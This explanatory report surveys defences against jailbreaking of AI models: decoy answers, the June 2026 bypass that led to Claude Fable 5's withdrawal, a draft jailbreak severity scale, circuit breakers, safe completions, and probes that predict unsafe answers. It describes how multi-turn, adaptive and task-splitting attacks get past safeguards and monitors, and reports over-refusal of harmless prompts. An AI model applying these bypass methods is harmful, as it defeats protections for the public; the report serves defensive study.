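### Decoy answers as a defence

Some researchers have proposed going further than Anthropic did by giving suspected attackers deliberately misleading answers. Zhao and colleagues built ProAct, a system that takes over when a model refuses a request. A second model writes a harmless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak, and a third checks whether it is convincing. One kind of decoy is meaningless text presented as an encoded version of the forbidden instructions.

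ProAct exploits the fact that automated attack tools have to judge for themselves whether they have succeeded. Let S_j(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge considers the answer r harmful, and let S_g(r) be 1 if it really is. ProAct looks for answers that maximise the expected value of

S_j(r) × (1 − S_g(r)).

This product is 1 only when the attacker's judge wrongly scores a harmless answer as a successful jailbreak. The tool then stops, so a decoy can end a series of attempts after one detection, whereas ordinary defences have to catch every dangerous attempt in the series.

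Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attack tools and four sets of harmful requests. ProAct reduced the attacks' success rate from 94% to 0% in the best case, and to below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations. The results were less consistent against X-Teaming, a tool that spreads its attack over several turns. On one set of requests, X-Teaming's success rate against a small Qwen model fell only from 97% to 78%.

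All four tools ran on their standard settings, which did not account for decoys. The test therefore shows that ProAct can fool existing tools, but not that it would withstand an attacker who knew about the defence and checked answers more carefully before stopping. Better automatic judging might not be enough to detect the decoys, since GPT-5 gave a sample of them an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance. A person who tried to use a decoy answer would eventually discover that it was meaningless.

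*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for longer conversations. It delays suspected attackers with ambiguous replies, then offers plausible suggestions that lead nowhere. In tests on four older models, including GPT-4, the defence reduced attack success by an average of 68.77% compared with other defences. It also misled attackers 118% more often and consumed 149% more of their time and computing.

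Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap also withstood an adaptive attacker under harsher conditions. But an attacker can adapt its questions to the replies without knowing that some are decoys, and knowing about the decoys would matter most once a provider deployed the system publicly.

Decoys also treat wrongly suspected users worse than hidden degradation does. Anthropic at least intended Fable 5 to remain helpful, whereas a chemistry student whom ProAct mistook for an attacker would get a fake answer. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of quality on a standard test of following instructions, but the test consists of ordinary tasks that give a model little reason to refuse and so rarely trigger a decoy. The result is therefore little evidence of how ProAct affects users whom the model refuses by mistake.

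Computer security defenders have taken this approach since at least the 1980s with honeypots, decoy systems that attract and record attackers. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, attackers now use scripts to recognise common ones. The possibility of a decoy still slows attackers down, because they have to check a target before risking a valuable technique on it. A honeypot does little harm to honest people, who have no reason to log in to a fake server, but a chatbot that sometimes gives false answers would force its ordinary users to check them too.

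## The June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5 and the model's withdrawal

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company withdrew the model from all customers. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models, including Opus 4.8, which already answered the requests flagged on Fable 5.

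### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected. On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

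Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

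The order used export controls. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) explains that US rules treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

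*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Earlier that month, the administration had issued an executive order on testing advanced models before release. The order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). One person familiar with the new controls told Axios that they amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

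On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal.

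### What the bypass produced

The Amazon researchers used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company disclosed the exploit code on June 30.

The exploit code makes the bypass harder to dismiss, because Anthropic classifies exploit writing in its published categories as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic nevertheless called the case borderline and said the technique had only reached into the safety margin.

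Anthropic based this judgment on tests of other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

These results are good evidence about the particular outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic gave no success rates, so a model that found a flaw once in 20 attempts would count the same as one that found it every time. Finding a flaw is also easier in code chosen because it contains one. A test on known flaws cannot show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model can find.

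### Measuring a bypass against the fallback

When a provider hands flagged requests to a weaker model, an attacker who fails to get past the safeguards may still get that model's help. The danger of a bypass therefore depends on what it yields beyond the fallback. For a given task, let b be the attacker's success rate with the strong model after the bypass, w the rate with the fallback model, and o the rate with the best other tool available. The uplift is

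b − max(w, o),

or zero if the result is negative.

Judging by Anthropic's launch tests, a bypass that only let an attacker reproduce known flaws would give an advantage of about 6 percentage points over the fallback, while one that unlocked exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine could give an advantage of nearly 80. The findings in Amazon's report involved known flaws, so they look much more like the first case.

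The comparison should count the fallback model's safeguards as well as its ability. If Opus 4.8 could do a task but would refuse it, w is close to zero and an attacker gains more by bypassing Fable 5. Anthropic said that other public models could find the reported vulnerabilities without any bypass, which answers this objection for them. It did not say the same about the exploit code.

A provider that compares its model with every other available tool can also dismiss jailbreaks that matter. Suppose two companies' models can both be jailbroken into writing the same exploit. Each company can rate its own jailbreak as harmless because the other's model is available, although the attacker would get the exploit from neither if both fixed the problem. A provider has less of an excuse when the alternative is its own fallback model, since it can tighten the safeguards on that model too.

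### Whether it was a serious failure

The government's order gave no details of its concern, so its position is known mainly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, the official said, so it could make sure the country's security agencies were ready.

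This argument is more about the model behind the safeguards than about what the Amazon researchers extracted from it. Anthropic's own launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. If researchers could get past the safeguards within days, officials had some reason to worry about what a more determined attacker would get from the model.

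Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the bypass or pausing access instead of treating the problem as isolated.

Anthropic replied that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would halt across the industry. That is plausible if any narrow jailbreak would trigger a recall, since Anthropic says every safeguard in use is vulnerable to them. But the rule the official described to Axios would affect only models at the level of Mythos or above.

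Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day, such as fixing bugs and testing the fixes. Kahn points out that attackers could use the same help, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

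About 100 security professionals, including people from Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denied that the models are "uniquely good" at this. They also warned that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while China's models were improving.

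Those who were more alarmed mostly made their case to officials in private, which makes it harder to assess. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. CNAS took a middle position two weeks after the withdrawal, calling the severity of the bypass contested. It also pointed to AISI's quick progress against Fable 5 before the launch. AISI's results are a reason for concern about the safeguards independent of Amazon's report.

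Anthropic had an interest in the answer because its most capable public model was off the market. It had also run the comparison tests and chosen the outside reviewer, Moussouris. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a journalist's account on Willison's blog. The letter's signatories work in a field whose members want access to such models. The administration had a long-running conflict with Anthropic, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning went against its financial interest, although Kahn reports that nobody has explained why Amazon tested Fable 5.

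Anthropic is probably right about the reported outputs. Anyone with the report could test the claim on other companies' models, and the letter's signatories named several of the same models as capable of similar work. The public evidence does not show how much further the technique could have gone.

### A draft scale for severity

The disagreement arose partly because companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors use the scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

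| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
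| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The assessor adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, or 125 times if it means five. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, as an example of CJS-0.

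Unlike the other axes, capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0 if it scores zero. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021 has a high capability gain, so the assessor adds the scores for breadth, ease and discoverability. Today, the model would do the same thing under the same jailbreak, but the capability gain is zero because the tools around it have improved, so the assessor stops there.

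A rating therefore needs a date, and it can rise as well as fall. If other companies tightened the safeguards on their models, attackers would have fewer alternatives, and the same jailbreak of Fable 5 could become more serious.

The rule also makes a bypass's rating depend heavily on whether it gives attackers no new capability or a little. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new, which would make it CJS-0. But the technique was simple and the press described it within days, so it would presumably score high on ease and discoverability. An assessor who saw even a slight capability gain would have to count those scores and could rate the bypass much higher.

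The draft also leaves assessors to judge which tools count as widely available and how to rate a technique that has so far produced only minor results but might produce worse ones. They can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it. Grounds for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a combination with other known weaknesses, and the lack of any quick fix. Moussouris thought the Amazon bypass was harmless but also believed that nobody could meaningfully fix it, which would be a reason to raise its rating under the draft.

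Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random.

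Anthropic's draft similarly leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project.

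CNAS proposes giving the job to two US government bodies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it on a separate set of four axes. One of these, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It records whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This would help estimate uplift over the fallback, because Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

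*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes a scale from 0 to 10 on which a technique scores higher if it works on more companies' models. This suits a buyer of jailbreaks who wants to know how many systems need repair. On Anthropic's scale, working on more companies' models can lower a technique's rating, because an attacker who can get the same result from many models gains little from any one of them.

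Anthropic's scheme has not visibly become the common standard the company wanted, and several rival schemes are in circulation. Anthropic still describes its scheme as an early draft.

### The repair and what it left open

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, as it does for other flagged cybersecurity requests.

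But Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who tries the Amazon technique now may get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The new classifier protects people mainly if the technique could also have unlocked work that only Fable 5 can do. The classifier also helped resolve the dispute with the government, which lifted the controls after Anthropic built it.

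Honest users get more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block the technique would make the model worse for defenders. The Resilient Cyber article's author triggered Fable 5's classifiers while using the model to look for research on jailbreaks, and Opus 4.8 took over.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict on the old safeguards is striking because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. However, Anthropic is the only public source for it, and it is broader than the claim about the Amazon technique. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this.

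Even a perfect block on one technique is little evidence that the classifiers stop others. If attackers could find 50 equally easy ways past the classifiers, blocking one would remove only 2% of them. Blocking it would solve the problem if it were the only way, but the 99% figure would be the same in both cases. A person who keeps trying may also succeed with a technique that rarely works, so Anthropic's claim that the remaining answers are weak matters.

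Reports from independent testers can give a rough idea of K. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ techniques and m of them are the same, the total is approximately

K ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If two teams each find ten jailbreak techniques and five of them are the same, the estimated total is about 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest techniques first. Anthropic could make this estimate from the reports it receives through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws.

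No developer can expect K to reach zero. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not cover how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, and better classifiers can increase that time.

In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 0DIN also claimed eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 from before the model's return. However, 0DIN makes money from such discoveries, and the number alone does not show how severe they were. Anthropic reported on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's toolkit did not find one in July either.

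Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards. Officials could then look for a bypass before release, when a delay would not disrupt existing users.

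## Circuit breakers and safe completions: limiting harm inside the model

An attacker who gets past the classifiers around a model still needs the model to write a harmful answer. Developers can train the model to write something less harmful instead, without handing the request to another model. Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, are meant to make a harmful answer become incoherent as the model writes it. OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 and later used in GPT-5.3-Codex, leave out the dangerous details and answer the rest.

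### Making harmful answers break down

A model trained to refuse usually keeps the ability to write the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal gets the answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt that ability. They reasoned that although jailbreaks come in endless forms, the model's activations while it writes a harmful answer do not depend on which jailbreak was used.

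The training uses two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training, and the training minimises

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(u, u′)) + c₂ · ‖v − v′‖.

Here u and u′ are the original and new activations on harmful text, and v and v′ are the original and new activations on harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new activations on harmful text away from the original ones, and the maximum stops the push once they are at right angles. The second term is the distance between the original and new activations on harmless text, so it penalises any change to the model's normal behaviour. At the start of training c₂ is zero, so only the first term applies, but by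 the end the two weights are equal.

The training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Unlike the steering vectors that Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the change is permanent and needs no detector to switch it on. When it works, an answer that starts to become harmful typically turns into gibberish.

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Llama's score on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. In a separate test of 100 requests for an agent to take harmful actions, compliance fell from 58% to 8%.

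The researchers also used the same data to train a probe that only monitors Llama's activations and stops the answer when they look harmful. Across five of the test settings, the better of two probes cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. A provider could therefore get much of the protection from monitoring and show the user a proper refusal instead of gibberish. However, the attackers in this test did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it.

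### Longer conversations and harmless questions

Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message, but real attackers can send more. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack models through a chat window. Up to three testers tried each request, each for at most 30 minutes.

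On Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the testers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 harmful requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. Successful attempts took the testers 13.9 minutes on average. Circuit breakers still performed best of the four defences in the study. Against the other three, the testers succeeded on 70.4% to 87.9% of requests. The lowest of those rates was against Cygnet, a model from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other methods. Zou and colleagues had reported an average attack success rate of 0.8% against Cygnet.

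Later work confirmed the weakness in longer conversations and found others:

- Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, measured a 54.2% success rate for automated multi-turn attacks and found that, late in a conversation, the model's activations on a harmful answer resembled those on harmless text.
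- Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with help from the method's inventors, but as an attacker with access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted system lack.
- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including 100% against circuit breakers.

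Some reported successes against circuit breakers are less harmful than they sound. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, scored the same attack with two automatic graders. One counted 90% of the attempts as successful, but it tended to judge an answer by its opening words, even when the rest was nonsense. The other counted 29%. Grader error doesn't account for the other results, because Li and colleagues had people review every success, Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand, and Schwinn and Geisler found only one wrongly counted success in a sample of outputs.

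Circuit breakers also interrupted harmless answers. In Zou and colleagues' sample of 500 ordinary requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. These results can both be right, since such prompts are rare in ordinary traffic.

The failures were also unpleasant for users. One of Li and colleagues' testers reported that a general question such as "what do doctors do?" could get a normal answer that turned into gibberish once it mentioned disease. After that, the conversation was spoiled and the user had to go back or start again. Zou and colleagues suggested detecting from the activations when a circuit breaker triggers and showing the user an explanation.

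### Repairing the method

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to extend circuit breakers to longer conversations without losing more harmless answers. They added harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data and a third term to the objective. This term separates the activations on harmless but sensitive questions from those on refusals. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, against one multi-turn attack.

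| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.0% | 1.7% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn examples | 63.0% | 6.7% |
| Circuit breakers, multi-turn examples added | 15.5% | 34.0% |
| X-Boundary | 17.5% | 5.3% |

The last figure makes X-Boundary look better than it is, because its training included harmless prompts from the same source as the test. X-Boundary refused 10.4% of the human-written prompts in XSTest, which is still clearly better than the 20.4% for circuit breakers with multi-turn examples. The original model refused 6.0%. However, the attack already existed, and nobody in the study adapted it to X-Boundary.

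Circuit breakers may also transfer poorly to models that reason before they answer. On a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they reduced the same attack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 34.0%. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models represent harmful content differently.

Simko and colleagues made a different change to the objective, which pulls the new activations on harmful text toward a common average and keeps those on harmless text away from that average. By the stricter grader, an attack on the model's internals succeeded 5% of the time with their version, compared with 29% with circuit breakers. They did not test it in longer conversations.

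*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) credits circuit breakers with keeping the success rate of unseen single-turn attacks near zero. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* calls them the "first adversarially robust alignment technique", a description that later tests support only for attackers who send one message and do not adapt to the defence.

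### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's safe completions address a different weakness of refusal training. When a model must either comply or refuse, its choice depends on the user's apparent intent, which small changes in wording can alter. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show OpenAI's o3 fully answering one question about igniting fireworks but refusing a differently worded request for the same information. They wanted the response to depend instead on what it would enable.

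In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, it writes answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h × s.

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, which reduces the reward to 0 however helpful the answer is. A minor violation gets a safety score between 0 and 1. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative, so a refusal that offers one scores higher than a bare refusal.

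Suppose someone asks how lock picking works. The person may be a hobbyist, a locked-out tenant or a burglar. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: pins of different lengths stop the lock from turning until the right key lifts them all | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Intermediate: adds why small manufacturing flaws make picking possible and which designs resist it | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
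| Full: adds the tools and movements for opening a particular model of lock | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The model learns to give the intermediate answer. A refusal that recommends a locksmith might score 0.3, and a bare refusal close to 0. Under refusal training, the model would have had only two options, the full answer or a refusal.

However, the reward does not make the policy an absolute limit. If the safety grader gave the full answer a more lenient 0.7, the answer's reward would also be 0.7, and the model would learn to give that answer. Multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness offset a minor violation, so the method depends on a grader that detects dangerous detail and penalises it heavily.

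A user's stated intent still matters. For example, under OpenAI's policy, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse even general information to someone who clearly says they want to do harm.

### How severe the remaining failures are

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training, using two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models: o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The main test used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers.

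In the controlled experiment, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept answers to openly malicious ones about as safe. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the other version just refused. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3.

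The researchers also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the share of all its answers that carried such a risk was about two-thirds lower than o3's, or more. But the two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for all of the difference.

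A lower share of severe failures can also be misleading. If a model gives ten unsafe answers and four are severe, the share is 40%. Adding ten trivial violations lowers it to 20% without preventing any harm. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious requests about crime and weapons, and Yuan and colleagues say the extra failures were probably mild.

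Their human evaluation avoids this problem by counting severe failures among all answers. Outside reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe from the safe-completion model than from the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. This is the best evidence that the training itself makes failures less severe.

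None of these prompts came from adaptive attackers working against the new model. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a comparison of commercial models, reports that single-message attacks on the later GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.68%. The test does not separate the effect of safe completions from that of the model's other safeguards, but it shows that longer conversations remain a problem for OpenAI's models too.

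### Useless answers and less specific ones

A working circuit breaker destroys the answer's value along with its harm, so it would count as a refusal in the fallback calculation for Fable 5. It is closer to an emergency stop than to graceful degradation. If it triggers by mistake, the user is worse off than with an ordinary refusal because they get no explanation. A safe completion resembles a fallback because it keeps much of the answer's value and removes much of the harm, but it doesn't need a second model.

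The two methods also fail differently under attack. Circuit breakers do not rely on the model's judgment of the request, because Zou and colleagues designed them to work after an attacker has bypassed the model's refusal. Safe completions rely on the model to judge how much detail is too much, and a jailbreak that distorts that judgment can lead the model to include the detail it would otherwise leave out.

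An attacker who receives gibberish or a refusal knows at once that the attempt has failed. A general answer makes the failure harder to recognize, but it also gives the attacker a topic to pursue with follow-up questions, which gibberish does not.

Developers can also improve refusals without offering partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

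### Assembling partial answers

A safe completion may be harmless on its own but still help someone who collects many of them. The reward scores each answer separately, so it does not measure the harm that several answers could do together.

An attacker gains little by collecting vague answers to the same question. A hundred general explanations of how locks work do not include the steps for opening a particular lock. If a project depends on a detail that is dangerous in itself, a model that withholds that detail from everyone blocks the project, however the attacker divides it into separate requests.

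A harmful project is harder to stop when every part of it is ordinary, because each question deserves a direct answer and the model gives one in full. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that split into an average of six harmless-looking parts. Circuit breakers probably do no better here, since harmless parts contain nothing harmful for them to redirect.

Fallbacks have the same gap, because an ordinary question contains nothing that would make a classifier send it to a weaker model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting up a question made the results worse when the strong model would answer it directly. An attacker who succeeds by splitting therefore benefits from the strong model's knowledge, which a fallback is supposed to withhold.

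A provider can respond by tracking what each user has already received. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that a monitor can stop an attacker's task before it is complete if it correctly groups the attacker's requests. Honest users who need only one or two parts of the task would lose nothing.

This fails if the attacker spreads the parts over identities that the provider cannot connect. When honest users ask for the same parts, the provider has to treat both groups alike, and stronger protection means blocking more honest requests. Suppose a project has k parts, the provider blocks each request for a part with probability b, and the attacker can try each part m times under new names. If the attempts are independent, the attacker gets every part with probability

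(1 − bᵐ)ᵏ.

If an attacker needs six parts and gets one try at each, blocking 10% of requests stops 47% of attackers. If the attacker gets three tries at each part, it stops fewer than 1%. To stop just over half of the attackers who try three times, the provider would have to block half of all honest requests for those parts.

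## Reading the reasoning of open models to predict an unsafe answer

When a model reasons before it answers, its provider has time to notice a problem before the user receives anything. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open models harmful requests and tested how well monitors could predict, before each model answered, whether its answer would be safe, which usually meant a refusal. The best monitor was a probe that used the model's activations during the reasoning instead of the text.

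### Cutting the reasoning sentence by sentence

The models belonged to two families, s1.1 and a set of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. In both cases the developers trained existing language models on worked solutions, largely to maths and science problems, and added no safety training afterwards. Such models reason better than the originals but often comply with harmful requests.

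For the main test, Chan and colleagues took 313 harmful prompts from StrongReject, a standard test set, and had s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, write up to 500 tokens of reasoning about each. They split each trace into sentences, removed them one at a time from the end, and had the model answer again from every shortened version. An automatic grader labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The labels show where the answer changes, for example if the model refuses after 12 sentences of reasoning but complies after 13.

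The traces averaged 33 sentences, so this produced 10,263 pairs of reasoning and answer. Many pairs are nearly identical because they share a prompt and most of a trace. The researchers therefore tested the monitors on prompts kept out of the training data.

Most of the monitors read the prompt and the text of the trace. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, a small text classifier called ModernBERT that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, the test sets' own harmfulness graders, and human readers.

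For the probe, the researchers recorded the activations in the model's last layer at the end of each sentence. They reduced these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. The probe learned one weight for each number and turned the weighted sum into an estimated probability of a safe answer. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic's classifiers has a similar form, but it scores the harm in an exchange as it unfolds instead of predicting a later answer.

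### How well each monitor predicted the answer

Chan and colleagues scored the monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A monitor with 90% precision and 10% recall scores 18 out of 100, although their average is 50. The researchers treated safe answers, which were rarer here, as the positive class, so recall is the share of safe answers that the monitor recognises, and precision is the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. The table gives the F1 scores for s1.1-7B on three sets of harmful prompts.

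| Monitor | Reads | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the rate of safe answers | Nothing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | Text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| The test set's own harmfulness grader | Text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The score for guessing equals the share of safe answers, so about 27% of the answers on StrongReject were safe, or 270 out of 1,000. If the probe's precision and recall are equal, it correctly labels 187 of those 270 traces as safe. It also labels 83 of the 730 unsafe ones as safe, so it misses about 11% of unsafe answers. Under the same assumption, GPT-4.1-nano would miss about 18%. The probe is clearly better, but a provider could not rely on it alone.

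The probe learned from examples of this particular model's behavior, examples that a general-purpose model reading the trace normally lacks. That advantage does not explain the whole gap, because the probe still scored higher than GPT-4.1 in a smaller comparison where both had the same 100 labelled examples.

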